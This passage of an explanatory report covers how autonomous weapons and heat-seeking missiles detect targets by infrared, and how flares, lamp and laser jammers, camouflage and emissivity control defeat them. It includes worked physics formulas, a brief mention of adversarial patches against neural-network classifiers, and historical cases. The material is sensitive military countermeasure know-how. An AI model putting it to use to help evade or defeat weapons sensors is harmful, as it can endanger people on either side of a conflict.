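# Deceiving the Sensors of Autonomous Weapons: Infrared Decoys, Concealment and Spoofing

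## How does an automated weapon find and follow a target?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. Gun turrets that guard a border, guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship, and drones that circle over an area until a target appears can all work this way. Heat-seeking missiles are similar, except that a person picks the target and the missile then steers itself. All these weapons act on sensor data and on information their makers and operators stored in them beforehand. An opponent who can falsify the sensor data can therefore make the weapon miss, fire at nothing or fire at the wrong thing, without touching it.

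The American Sidewinder, the first heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile, went into combat in September 1958, according to *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy primer. Its spread drove the development of countermeasures, meaning anything that stops a weapon from finding, following or hitting its target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates software that picks out targets by itself to the 1970s.

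### From sensor to shot

A simple example of an automated weapon is a turret that watches a stretch of fence at night, with a machine gun on a motorised mount, a thermal camera, a daylight camera and a computer. Each camera turns incoming radiation into a grid of numbers many times a second. Detection software searches the grid for anything that differs from its surroundings by more than a threshold and reports it as a candidate. Classification software then labels the candidate, for example as a person, vehicle or animal. Older software does this with simple measurements of size, shape and speed. Newer software uses a neural network, a program whose developers have adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on many example images. The network returns a score for each possible class.

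Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next, estimates the object's speed and direction, and predicts where it will be when the bullets arrive. The decision to fire comes last, and a person or a programmed rule makes it based on whether the object has the right label, a high enough score and a position inside the permitted zone. Some systems track before they classify, because movement helps to tell a man from a bush. In either order, errors in earlier steps carry through to later ones, so a tracker will follow a goat mistaken for a soldier as precisely as it would follow a real soldier.

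Real turrets have been cruder than this outline may suggest. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models in 2017, two from South Korea and one from Israel. All three combined daylight and infrared cameras and recognised people chiefly by heat and patterns of motion, so they could not tell a civilian from a soldier. (Ukrainian forces have since deployed automated turrets against drones.) Other weapons used equally simple criteria, identifying tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. The computer of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving.

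Automated weapons differ in how much control a person has over firing. The campaign group Human Rights Watch says a weapon has a human "in the loop" if it fires only on a person's command, "on the loop" if it fires by itself while a person watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if it fires with nobody commanding it or able to override it. One weapon can offer all three modes. DODAAM designed its South Korean Super aEgis II turret to carry out every step by itself. Prospective buyers reportedly worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. According to the company, every customer at the time of the survey had chosen that mode.

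Weapons that must react within seconds tend to operate without direct human involvement. Of the 154 systems with automatic targeting in the 2017 survey, 50 used the software only to advise an operator, while 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement. The rest were mostly unarmed or could not be classified from public information. Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. On a tank, for example, a protection system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile is launched from at least 400 metres away, and no person could approve a shot within 300 milliseconds.

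A homing missile follows the same chain, but a human carries out the first steps. US Army Materiel Command's *AMC-SWMO Countermeasures Study* (1992) describes how a gunner uses the Javelin anti-tank missile. The gunner searches the ground through a sight, frames the target, locks the missile onto it and fires. After that, no human is involved, and the missile relies entirely on its seeker, the sensor and tracking electronics that steer a missile or drone to its target. The simplest munitions have only one step. A sensor-fuzed munition, for example, scans the ground below it as it falls and fires when its signal crosses preset thresholds.

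The seeker's tracker measures how far the target lies from the centre of the view and turns the optics to cancel the difference. Two ships are on a collision course if each keeps the same bearing from the other while the distance between them shrinks. Anti-aircraft missiles use the same principle, called proportional navigation. Whenever the direction to the target begins to drift, the missile turns until the drift stops, so it flies towards a point ahead of the aircraft. The missile steers by the direction of whatever the tracker is following, so if the tracker shifts from an engine to a burning flare, the missile flies an intercept course to the flare.

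The operator's role varies between drones. The operator of a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target, may set only the area, the time and the type of target in advance. The Israeli Harpy can find and attack radar stations in this way. With a small attack drone that has automatic final guidance, the pilot steers by video and chooses the target by marking it on the screen. The drone's tracker then follows that object for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails. Although a person has classified the target, deceiving the tracker can still make the drone miss it.

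### Heat as a signal

Much of this report concerns infrared sensors because many of these weapons rely on them and heat is hard to get rid of. Every object above absolute zero emits electromagnetic radiation, and at everyday temperatures nearly all of it is infrared, with wavelengths too long for the eye to see. A sensor can detect this radiation in total darkness without emitting anything itself, so the target gets no warning.

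A hotter object radiates more strongly. The total power from an ideal surface grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A hotter object also radiates at shorter wavelengths, and Wien's law gives the wavelength at which the radiation peaks:

peak wavelength in micrometres = 2898 / temperature in kelvin

The wavelength at which an object radiates most strongly, in micrometres, is 2897.77 divided by its temperature in kelvin (UNLV, *Wien's law*). Human skin at 305 K (32 °C) peaks at 2898 / 305 = 9.5 micrometres. An engine part at 900 K (627 °C) peaks at 2898 / 900 = 3.2 micrometres and radiates about 76 times as much per square centimetre as skin. That engine temperature is realistic, since White puts the visible hot parts of aircraft engines at roughly 450 to 650 °C.

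Engineers divide the infrared into bands, but textbooks rarely agree on the borders. A common division puts the short-wave band at about 1 to 3 micrometres, the mid-wave band at 3 to 5 and the long-wave band at 8 to 14. (White's mid-wave band runs from 1.5 to 6.) Gaps remain between the bands because water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb much of the radiation there. In the short-wave band, a sensor receives mostly reflected sunlight. The mid-wave band is well suited to detecting hot engines, and as of 2012 almost all heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles used it. People, soil and the outer skins of vehicles radiate mainly in the long-wave band. The thermal cameras that *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) compares operate there, at about 7.5 to 14 micrometres, and detect temperature differences of 0.05 °C or less.

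Even a sensitive sensor can miss a warm object, because it finds objects by contrast, the difference between an object's signature and that of its background. A signature is whatever an object gives off or reflects that a sensor can pick up. White gives the example of a human body at 37 °C in front of ground at 20 °C. By the fourth-power rule, if both surfaces are equally good radiators, the body gives off only about 25 per cent more than the ground. If the sun warms the ground to 37 °C, the difference vanishes, and if the ground gets hotter still, the person appears dark against it. Three infrared images of one aircraft, taken about 20 seconds apart, show the same effect, with the aircraft bright over cool sea, almost invisible over a patchwork of plants and bare soil, and dark over warm land.

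For a target too distant to show any shape, White gives the signal that reaches the sensor as a short formula, here without its dependence on wavelength:

signal = t × (L_target − L_background) × A / D²

L is the radiation from each unit of the target's surface towards the sensor, A is the target's visible area, D is the distance between them, and t is the fraction of the radiation that passes through the air. Doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter, and the extra air weakens it further.

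A weapon's detector determines what it can do with the signal. Early heat-seekers had a single detector, which measured how much radiation arrived but not where it came from. To find the direction, designers spun a disc with clear and opaque segments in front of the detector. This made the target's signal flicker, and the timing of the flicker showed which side of centre the target was on. Narrow spokes on the disc also helped to suppress the signal from sunlit clouds, because a cloud covers several spokes at once while a distant aircraft fits within one. This kind of seeker follows a small, bright spot without forming a picture.

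A thermal camera has an array of detectors, one for each pixel. Commercial arrays in 2012 ranged from 128 × 128 to 1,280 × 1,024 pixels, and White noted that missile designers were beginning to adopt them. Software can measure the shape, size and movement of objects in the image, so a weapon can reject a hot spot that does not look like an aircraft. This works only while the target fills enough pixels.

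### Pixels on target

Suppose each pixel of the turret's thermal camera covers an angle of 0.1 milliradian, which spans 10 centimetres at a distance of 1 kilometre. At that distance, a person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall is 5 pixels wide and 17 pixels tall. At 2 kilometres, the same person is 2.5 pixels wide.

*Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that a patch of 5 × 5 pixels is enough to detect people with a thermal camera if people are the only expected targets and false alarms are not a major concern. Both conditions are reasonable for a rescue aircraft over open water, but neither holds for a gun beside a field with deer and farmers in it.

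A rule of thumb from the 1950s, Johnson's criteria, puts numbers on the difference. It counts how many cycles, pairs of one light and one dark line, an imager can resolve across a target; one cycle takes two pixels. An observer has an even chance of detecting that something is there at about 0.75 cycles. The values that engineers usually pair with this figure are 3 cycles for recognition (is it a person or a vehicle?) and 6 for identification (what kind of person or vehicle?). *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) uses a standard curve to turn cycles into probabilities. If x is the number of cycles on the target divided by the number needed for an even chance, then

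P = x^E / (1 + x^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7x

For the turret's camera, counting cycles across the person's width, the curve gives these results:

| Distance | Pixels across the person | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 10 | over 99% | 88% | 35% |
| 1 km | 5 | over 99% | 35% | 7% |
| 2 km | 2.5 | 88% | 7% | 1% |

At 1 kilometre the camera almost certainly shows that something warm is there, but probably not what it is. These figures are rough because they are for people looking at a screen, not for software, and they assume good contrast. Contrast also falls with distance. In the 2019 model, the apparent temperature difference shrinks as the path through the air lengthens, and the imager needs a larger difference to resolve finer detail.

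Software tests point to similar sizes. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports on thermal cameras that detect pedestrians for cars. At a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, the software needed a person to be 10 pixels tall with a low-resolution camera and 15 with a sharper one, which meant ranges of 90 and 140 metres. A person 1 kilometre from the turret, at 17 pixels tall, would only just be large enough. A longer lens puts more pixels on the target but narrows the view. The maker of the Super aEgis II advertised a night range of 2.2 kilometres for locking on to a human-sized target, which does not establish who or what the target is.

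### Other sensors

Few weapons depend on infrared alone. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure an object's distance and speed. It works in darkness and in most weather, but its transmissions can reveal its presence. Visible-light cameras record fine detail and colour but need light and clear air. Lidar measures distance with reflected laser light. The range camera in *Fusion of Range and Thermal Images for Person Detection* (2016) similarly sends out near-infrared light and uses the phase of the reflection to compute a distance for each pixel. Acoustic sensors detect the sound of a propeller, an engine or a shot, and several microphones together can determine its direction.

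### Countermeasures and the errors they cause

The US Army Materiel Command sorted countermeasures against guided weapons into signature alteration, obscurants, decoys and deception, and jammers and directed-energy weapons. In the formula for the infrared signal, signature alteration brings L_target closer to L_background, for instance with camouflage nets or an exhaust that points away from the sensor. Obscurants such as smoke or fog lower t by blocking the view between sensor and target. A decoy imitates a target and adds a second source somewhere else, leaving the real target's signal unchanged. Jammers and directed-energy weapons send energy into the sensor, either enough to blind it or in a form that produces a false reading, which is called spoofing.

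The Army's list does not include misleading the classifier, which means causing the software to mislabel a target because of its appearance. This can happen even when the sensor works properly and the target is in the open with its contrast intact. The omission made sense in 1992. According to the study, smart munitions then had "minimal capability to discriminate among target classes or target types", so there was hardly a classifier to mislead. Weapons that use neural networks do have one, and an attacker can try to mislead it with an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make the network misread the scene.

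None of these methods works against every sensor. According to the Army study, a weapon is vulnerable only if it has a weakness, the enemy can reach it under battlefield conditions, and the enemy has both the means and the intention to exploit it. For example, a low-energy laser at 1.06 micrometres will not blind a seeker that filters out everything except 8 to 12 micrometres, even if the two point straight at each other. Designers can deliberately add features to defeat a countermeasure. These are called counter-countermeasures, and they usually make the weapon more expensive, heavier or less sensitive.

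Every successful deception causes a missed target (a real target that the system fails to report), a false target (something the system wrongly reports as a target), or both. Smoke and camouflage cause missed targets. A decoy causes a false target and, against a missile, which can strike only once, usually a missed target as well. False targets also occur without deception. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the false detection rate of target-recognition software rises significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes cluttered.

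Designers cannot eliminate both missed targets and false alarms by tuning the detector. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* treats the detection threshold as a compromise, because lowering it lets the system find people further away but also causes more false alarms. In a car, these errors lead at worst to a collision or a needless stop. An armed turret may let an attacker through or fire on a farmer. An opponent can exploit the compromise by combining decoys with camouflage. Enough decoys will push the turret's operators to raise the threshold for firing, which gives a man under a camouflage net, whose detection score was already low, a better chance of walking past.

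## Why do heat-seeking missiles follow flares, and what have designers done about it?

Early heat-seeking missiles could not separate two hot objects in the same view. The single detector behind the spinning disc added up all the radiation that reached it, and the tracker steered by the sum. A burning flare added a second, much stronger signal, which moved the missile's aim point away from the aircraft. Since then, missile designers and flare designers have each responded to the other's improvements.

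### How a flare captures a seeker

White explains the effect with the oldest design, the spin-scan seeker. Half of its spinning disc has spokes and the other half is often a uniform grey, so the target's flicker strengthens and weakens once per turn. The timing of this change gives the target's direction, and the size of the change depends on how bright the target is and how far it lies from the centre. A target exactly in the centre produces no signal, so the tracker keeps turning the optics until the signal disappears.

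Two sources in view produce two such signals, and the detector adds them. The sum vanishes where they cancel, which is the centre of the two sources weighted by their brightness, like the balance point of a seesaw. If the aircraft has brightness A and a flare at distance d from it has brightness F, then

distance of the aim point from the aircraft = d × F / (A + F)

If the flare is four times as bright as the aircraft, this gives d × 4/5, so the missile aims four fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. The shift is tiny at first because the flare has only just left the aircraft, but the flare slows down quickly in the air and falls away, so d grows.

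If the seeker's view extends 1 degree to each side of its centre, then when the flare is 1 degree from the aircraft, the aircraft is 0.8 degrees off centre and the flare 0.2. The aircraft reaches the edge of the view at a separation of 1.25 degrees, which is about 22 metres if the missile is 1 kilometre away. In practice the tracker shifts to the flare a little sooner, because the signal grows with distance from the centre only up to a maximum and then declines towards the edge. Once the aircraft has passed that maximum, it affects the tracker less as it drifts outwards. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a lost target in flight, so an aircraft that leaves the view has escaped.

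To draw a missile away, a flare must outshine the aircraft at the wavelengths the seeker detects while both are in the seeker's field of view. If the flare burns out before the aircraft has left that field of view, the missile resumes tracking the aircraft. If the flare drops away faster than the tracker can turn, the seeker loses it. White adds that a flare has to meet these conditions from every direction and at every speed and altitude the aircraft flies at.

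Decoys have to be small because space on an aircraft is scarce. The most common US Navy decoy is a tube less than 15 centimetres long and 4 centimetres wide. A decoy that small can outshine a jet engine only by being far hotter, and this temperature difference gave missile designers their first way to tell the two apart.

### Measuring colour

Because hotter objects radiate at shorter wavelengths, a seeker that measures the same source in two wavelength bands can estimate how hot it is. Planck's law gives the radiance L of an ideal surface at wavelength λ (in micrometres) and absolute temperature T (in kelvin):

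L = a / [λ⁵ × (e^(b/λT) − 1)], with b = 14,388

The constant a cancels when the radiance at 2 micrometres is divided by the radiance at 4 micrometres:

L(2) / L(4) = 32 × (e^(b/4T) − 1) / (e^(b/2T) − 1)

For a 700 K engine part, the ratio is 32 × 169.5 / 29,056, or about 0.19. For a flare at 2,200 K, it is 32 × 4.13 / 25.3, or about 5.2. Even an engine part at 650 °C, the top of the range that White gives, reaches only about 0.64. A seeker that rejects every source with a ratio above 1 would thus reject the flare and keep the engine. A bigger or closer flare gives the same ratio, so extra brightness does not help it. (The air absorbs the two wavelengths unequally, which shifts the numbers somewhat with distance.)

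White describes two ways to build such a test. The seeker can have two detectors, each behind its own filter, or one detector behind a disc whose segments pass different bands.

As better detectors became available, missile designers also moved to longer wavelengths, from roughly 2–3 micrometres in early missiles to 4–5 in later ones. The change mainly increased range and let missiles attack from any side, since early seekers detected little except the hot parts visible from behind, but it also removed much of the flare's advantage. By Planck's law, a surface at 2,200 K emits about 1,150 times as much radiation per square centimetre as one at 700 K at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, but only 41 times as much at 4 micrometres and about 7 times as much at 10. White reported in 2012 that no anti-aircraft missile or countermeasure yet used the long-wave band.

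### Sudden brightening, closer matches and mixed decoys

The speed at which a flare lights up also helps distinguish it from an aircraft. The flare has to become bright while it is still beside the aircraft, so the seeker's signal jumps. White considers this jump too weak a clue to use alone, because an aircraft can also brighten, for example when it turns its exhaust towards the missile. But a missile can use the jump to trigger its other tests.

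Flare designers responded to the colour test with decoys whose spectrum is closer to an aircraft's. These use materials that react with oxygen in the air, while an ordinary flare carries everything it needs to burn. They usually radiate less than ordinary flares, and their output changes with altitude and airspeed, so they are best used on aircraft that are not very hot or as a supplement to ordinary flares. To pass the brightening test, designers made flares that light up slowly. A slow flare may still be dim when it leaves the seeker's view, so it works best against a distant missile, and White does not regard it as dependable by itself.

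No single decoy was good enough, because aircraft crews did not know which type of missile was attacking them. A heat-seeking missile emits nothing that identifies its type, and in 2012 no fielded system could tell one type from another. Crews therefore released several kinds of decoy together and in succession. The mixture also helps because the scene changes as the missile approaches. White notes that a combination that fails when the missile is 10,000 feet away may save the aircraft at 2,000 feet. Proietti, in an entry for the online encyclopaedia Emsopedia, likewise lists the number and type of flares and the timing and direction of their release among the factors that determine whether a missile follows them.

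Mixtures use up flares quickly. A typical Navy dispenser block holds 30 cartridges, so a crew that releases flares continuously over a target area before anyone has fired will soon run out. White rates this preventive use as highly effective against all heat-seeking missiles. Waiting for a launch saves flares but is less effective and requires a reliable warning. Uncrewed weapons now carry decoys too. The War Zone's *Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missile Filmed Firing-Off Decoy Flares* describes a Russian cruise missile that releases flares in flight, probably at programmed points.

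### The 1987 trial of the AIM-9P

In the mid-1980s the Mujahedeen in Afghanistan were firing the SA-7b, a Soviet shoulder-launched missile, at Soviet aircraft. The missile has no counter-countermeasures, and flares defeat it easily. In 1986 the United States supplied the more advanced Stinger, and Soviet losses rose so much that aircraft had to fly at night or at high altitude. White reports that the Soviet Union then sped up its flare development and fitted more aircraft with dispensers.

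A dispenser from that war reached an American squadron that flew Soviet-built fighters over Nevada to train US pilots. Jack Manclark oversaw this secret programme from 1985 to 1987, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg*, and later described the episode to Bill Sweetman of *Aviation Week*. The National Interest's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) reproduces his account, and Palmer (2012), in *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron*, copied the central passage the week Sweetman's story appeared.

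According to Manclark, the CIA gave the squadron a flare dispenser from a Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. The squadron then tried it against the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder with a seeker designed to reject flares. The designers had built the missile to reject American flares, and it ignored those and went straight for the aircraft, but it followed the Soviet ones. Manclark recalled that the Soviet flares "were dirty, and none of them looked the same", and that they differed from American ones in burn time, intensity and separation.

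A rejection rule is a boundary between two groups of measurements, and designers have to draw it with the examples they have. Take the colour test again. If every flare in the designers' collection had a ratio near 5, they might well set the limit at 3, to be sure of never rejecting a hot engine. A flare that burned at 1,400 K would have a ratio of about 2.3 and pass as an aircraft. The same can happen with the speed at which a flare brightens or falls behind. Irregular manufacture makes matters worse for the missile, because a batch of flares that all behave differently offers no single value to reject. (Engineers who train neural networks know this kind of failure as distribution shift.)

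The evidence for the trial is one officer's memory after 25 years. The published quotation omits the number of runs, the distances, and whether the squadron fired missiles or only observed what their seekers followed. It suggests that a seeker can pass its tests against one side's flares and fail against the other's, which agrees with White's account of how rejection works, but it doesn't show that crude flares are better than good ones. Manclark also said that whenever the squadron obtained a real Soviet surface-to-air missile, it differed from the squadron's simulator. He chose the AIM-9P as his example because it had left service, and said the same had happened with weapons still in use that he could not discuss.

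### Jamming with a flickering lamp

In the late 1960s, while work on flares and ways to defeat them continued, engineers began developing infrared jammers, which stay on the aircraft. The early ones used an electric arc lamp or a glowing element behind a moving shutter. They promised to solve two problems with flares, because a jammer doesn't run out and a crew can leave it on without waiting for a warning.

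A spin-scan seeker works out a target's direction from the timing of a flicker, so a lamp that flickers at the right moments can produce a false direction. If the lamp's pulses reach the detector during the part of the turn when the aircraft's own signal is weak, the combined signal looks like a target on the opposite side of the centre. The tracker then turns away from the aircraft towards a point where there is no source, whereas a flare draws it towards a real one.

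The crew cannot see how the missile's disc is turning, so the jammer varies its flicker through a range of rates. This makes the apparent target circle the real one, and the missile's aim wobbles. If the lamp is bright enough compared with the aircraft, the wobble grows into an outward spiral until the aircraft leaves the missile's view. Even a smaller wobble disturbs the missile's flight and makes some shots miss. Most shoulder-launched missiles explode only on contact, so a near miss does not set them off.

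A jamming lamp works only if it is bright enough. In early seekers, the grey half of the disc let through about half the radiation, so a lamp had to be twice as bright as the aircraft just to balance its signal. During the rest of each cycle, the lamp adds to the aircraft's own radiation and makes the aircraft visible from further away. An aircraft with a weak jammer may therefore be worse off than one with none.

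### Conical scanning

The spin-scan seeker is easy to jam because the target is always in its view, so false pulses can enter at any point in the rotation. Designers removed this weakness by tilting one of the mirrors slightly, so that the view sweeps around in a circle. This is called conical scanning, and radar engineers had used it for decades. When the missile points straight at its target, the target's image travels around the rim of the disc at a constant distance from its centre and produces an even flicker. When the aim is off, the image crosses the spokes at varying distances from the centre, and the flicker speeds up and slows down. If the error is large, the target leaves the view for part of each sweep, which is exactly when a jammer would need to send its pulses.

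A jammer can sometimes push a conical-scan seeker off its target because real optics scatter light from outside the field of view onto the detector if the light is strong enough. In theory, perfect optics would prevent this. The jammer can also disturb the missile's flight without breaking its lock.

In the early 1970s, testers fired the American Redeye, a shoulder-launched missile with conical scanning, at a target drone that carried a jammer. The first seventeen shots missed. The testers turned the jammer off for the eighteenth, and it hit. White warns against trusting this result. The Redeye used a shorter wavelength, at which a lamp can more easily outshine an aircraft, and the wide misses came from an overloaded stage in its electronics that no other missile had. When jammed, later conical-scan missiles missed less often and by smaller distances. The testers wanted to learn about conical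 scanning, but the live firings, though accurate for the Redeye, gave them rather little information about it.

### Seekers that form an image

Later seekers replaced conical scanning by sweeping one or two detectors with a very narrow view across the scene in a rosette or cross pattern. This scan gave the seeker a coarse image, and because the detectors viewed each point only briefly, a jamming lamp had little opportunity to interfere. The latest seekers use a detector array, which captures the whole view at once, as a camera does.

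In a seeker with a single detector, the flare and the aircraft merge into one signal, and the missile steers for a point between them. A seeker with a detector array forms an image in which the two occupy different pixels once they are far enough apart, so the software can follow one and ignore the other. To deceive this kind of seeker, a flare must resemble the aircraft closely enough that the software follows the flare instead.

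The software compares shapes better at short range. Suppose a seeker spreads 128 × 128 pixels over a view 2 degrees wide. An aircraft 15 metres long, seen from the side, spans 55 pixels at 1 kilometre, 11 at 5 kilometres and about 5 at 10 kilometres. It spans fewer when seen from straight behind. At long range the aircraft is a small blob, much like a flare, so the seeker has to rely on colour, brightness and motion. A flare also overlaps with the aircraft in the image for the first moments after release.

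In 2012, White expected imaging missiles to be the hardest for aircraft to defeat and thought crews might need to use flares and jammers together against them. White also expected that, over the next decade, decoys would remain the most effective widely used countermeasure and missiles would move from imaging in one band to imaging in several.

### Laser jammers

Lamps could not outshine an aircraft by enough to jam newer seekers, so jammer designers turned to lasers, which laboratories had shown in the mid-1970s could jam a missile. A laser's advantage is its narrow beam. White compares it with a lamp that radiates all around the aircraft in a band 30 degrees high. The same power in a beam 1 degree wide would reach the missile about 14,000 times as strongly. This makes up for the low power of lasers at these wavelengths, so the jammer can again push the missile's aim off the aircraft.

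The narrow beam must hit the missile's optics, however, so the aircraft needs a sensor that detects the launch and passes an accurate direction to a tracker that can point the laser. Like the turret in the previous chapter, the sensor must balance the risk of missing real targets against the risk of false alarms. In Iraq, people fired shoulder-launched missiles from distances of under 1 to 2 kilometres, which leaves seconds to react, and cities are full of hot objects that the sensor can mistake for missiles.

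Designers of warning sensors look for features that a missile cannot easily avoid. A burning rocket motor emits ultraviolet light in a narrow band that has almost no natural background near the ground, because ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs that part of sunlight. A missile on a collision course stays at the same bearing while the landscape moves behind it. It also brightens in a characteristic way. If a motor of constant output becomes four times as bright in two seconds, its distance has halved, and at constant speed the missile will arrive in two more seconds. White considers none of these signs sufficient alone. Air-to-air missiles are even harder to detect, because their motors may burn out miles away and leave only a warm metal body.

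White expected missile designers to counter laser jammers by hardening the optics and by letting the missile steer towards the jamming beam. Jammer designers eventually aimed to build a laser strong enough to damage the seeker. Lamp jammers remain useful because so many old missiles are still in circulation. By 2012 the SA-7b and its successors had spread to almost every country.

### The missed shot over Syria

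On 18 June 2017, US Navy fighters intercepted a Syrian Su-22, an attack aircraft from the early 1970s, near Tabqa in northern Syria. After the Su-22 released its weapons close to US-backed forces, Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel, flying an F/A-18E, fired at it from behind with an AIM-9X, the modern Sidewinder, which has an imaging seeker. The missile missed. Tremel then fired a radar-guided AIM-120, which hit, and the Syrian pilot ejected.

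Many accounts attribute the miss to flares. The Dupuy Institute's *New Details of Shoot Down* (2017) summarises a CNN report from that week saying that Tremel fired from half a mile away and the Su-22's flares made the missile miss. Lawrence, in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, repeats a suggestion from *Popular Mechanics* that the missile was tuned to American flares and not Soviet ones, but has no idea how plausible this is. In that version, Tremel fired from 1.5 miles away. The National Interest connected the miss to Manclark's story and speculated that the AIM-9X might be one of the weapons he could not talk about. Task & Purpose's *The F/A-18 Super Hornet that pulled off the US’s first air-to-air kill*, written later, still says that flares drew the missile away.

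The pilots spoke on a public panel that September. The War Zone's *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down* reports from the panel that the missile left its rail trailing smoke and quickly disappeared, and that it was unclear why it had failed to follow the Su-22 or where it had gone. Nobody on the panel mentioned Syrian flares. In the article's view, the missile simply malfunctioned, as complicated devices do after years of hard landings and violent manoeuvres. The article calls it "just silly" to blame flares with such confidence, since the makers test the Sidewinder against many kinds of decoy, but it allows that the seeker may have weaknesses under particular conditions.

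The flares the pilots mentioned were American. Before the attack, Tremel flew close over the Su-22 three times and released flares in front of it as a warning. Early reports may have confused the two aircraft, though the only evidence for this is the coincidence.

The malfunction theory fits the pilots' account better, and the flare theory relies heavily on an analogy with a different missile 30 years earlier. Neither has much direct support. A pilot close behind a target would probably notice flares, but the fact that the panel did not mention any does not prove that there were none. A single miss is also weak evidence, because earlier Sidewinders often missed, for many different reasons. The National Interest gives their hit rate as 16 per cent in the first years of the Vietnam War, with 29 hits from 187 launches, and 67 per cent in the Gulf War of 1991.

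Cockpit recordings might settle the matter, but The War Zone was told they were classified. The Aviationist's *Here’s The Video Of The Syrian Su-22 Fitter Being Shot Down* (2017) describes public footage of the AIM-120 hitting the aircraft, which nobody disputes.

### What is public about current seekers

The general principles in this chapter are public because the US Navy chose to publish them. White writes in the foreword that details of military infrared technology, missiles and countermeasures are necessarily classified, and that the Navy teaches its full courses at that level. The unclassified text omits the wavelength bands that particular missiles use, and its infrared pictures are of the F-4 and F-14, which the United States has retired.

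The public record gives the type of seeker that current missiles use and the purpose of the design. The AIM-9X has an imaging array, and its designers meant it to reject decoys. White also reproduces pictures taken with instruments on the Israeli Python-5, sharp enough to show the warm rotor blades of a helicopter. Neither source explains how the software uses that detail when a flare appears. According to The National Interest, the hit rates of the AIM-9X and the current AIM-120 are classified.

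Secrecy of this kind can last for decades. *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)* (Toothman and Loughmiller, 1971), a study the US Naval Research Laboratory completed in July 1971, examined how well flares protected two American fighters against the Soviet copy of the first Sidewinder. The Navy approved it for public release in 2002, when the missile was more than 40 years old. No comparable study is public on how often flares defeat the imaging seekers now in service.

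## What hides a warm object from an infrared sensor?

Flares and jammers leave the aircraft's own heat in view and give the seeker something else to follow, whereas concealment changes or blocks the target's own signal. A covering can lower the object's apparent temperature, which is the temperature calculated from the radiation a thermal camera receives, or match it to the background. Much of the camouflage that fails lowers the apparent temperature without matching it to the background. Smoke, fog or a solid screen can also block the radiation before it reaches the sensor.

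### Emissivity and the reflected sky

An opaque surface sends out radiation of its own and reflects some from its surroundings. Its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of an ideal surface's radiation that it emits at the same temperature. Skin, cloth and soil usually have values above 0.9, and polished metal has values below 0.1. Whatever share an opaque surface does not emit, it reflects, so US Army Materiel Command warns that cutting the emission increases the reflection. With the fourth-power law from the first chapter, and temperatures in kelvin, the result is roughly

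T_apparent⁴ = emissivity × T_object⁴ + (1 − emissivity) × T_surroundings⁴

*Graphene Based Adaptive Thermal Camouflage* (2018) describes a laboratory surface covering a body held at 40 °C. Applying a voltage can shift the surface's emissivity between about 0.3 and 0.8. If the surroundings are at 20 °C, the formula gives an apparent temperature of 36 °C at the higher emissivity and 26 °C at the lower, which is still 6 °C warmer than the surroundings. A gold-coated sample in the same study, which reflected nearly all infrared radiation, always appeared to be at the background temperature.

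Outdoors, a surface can also reflect the sky, which is often far colder than the ground. If the surface with an emissivity of 0.3 reflects a sky that radiates like an object at −23 °C, the 40 °C body appears to be at about 1 °C and stands out as a cold patch against ground at 20 °C. Indoor results are therefore a poor guide to performance outdoors. In *Graphene-enabled adaptive infrared textiles* (2020), for example, radiation from the 21 °C room limited how cold the fabric could look.

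The viewing direction matters for the same reason. A sheet lying flat reflects the sky towards a drone overhead, while its upright edge reflects the landscape towards someone on the ground. Emissivity also changes with angle. In an image from *Broadband directional control of thermal emission* (2020), the samples the camera saw at the most slanted angle looked warmest, and the bare metal support reflected the sky and looked cold.

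### Where the heat goes

Insulation keeps the outside of a covering cool by slowing the flow of heat from within, but the object underneath keeps producing heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, or 50 watts per square metre when spread over a 2-square-metre cloak. In still air, a surface sheds roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, so the outside of the cloak settles at about 5 °C above them. A soldier who has been running produces several times as much heat. Thicker insulation delays the warming, but the wearer then overheats and warm air escapes at the neck and hem. A cloak can therefore work when a soldier puts it on and fail later, even if the surroundings have not changed.

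Low emissivity makes the heat problem worse because a surface that radiates poorly also cools poorly. One answer is to release the heat at wavelengths that sensors do not use. *A visible - infrared compatible camouflage photonic crystal* (2021) tests a layered surface that emits strongly at 5 to 8 micrometres, between the mid-wave and long-wave bands, and weakly within those bands. On a heating plate, the sample looked cooler than it was to both a mid-wave and a long-wave camera. This was a laboratory test of a small flat sample, and damage along its edge weakened the effect.

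Vehicles produce far more heat. Designers can redirect the exhaust, but the gas then warms something else. US Army Materiel Command notes that an imaging seeker looking at a dug-in tank may detect the pit wall, which the exhaust has heated. The pit may also hide the tank from the front but leave it fully exposed from above, on freshly dug soil that differs in temperature from the undisturbed ground around it.

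### Matching the background

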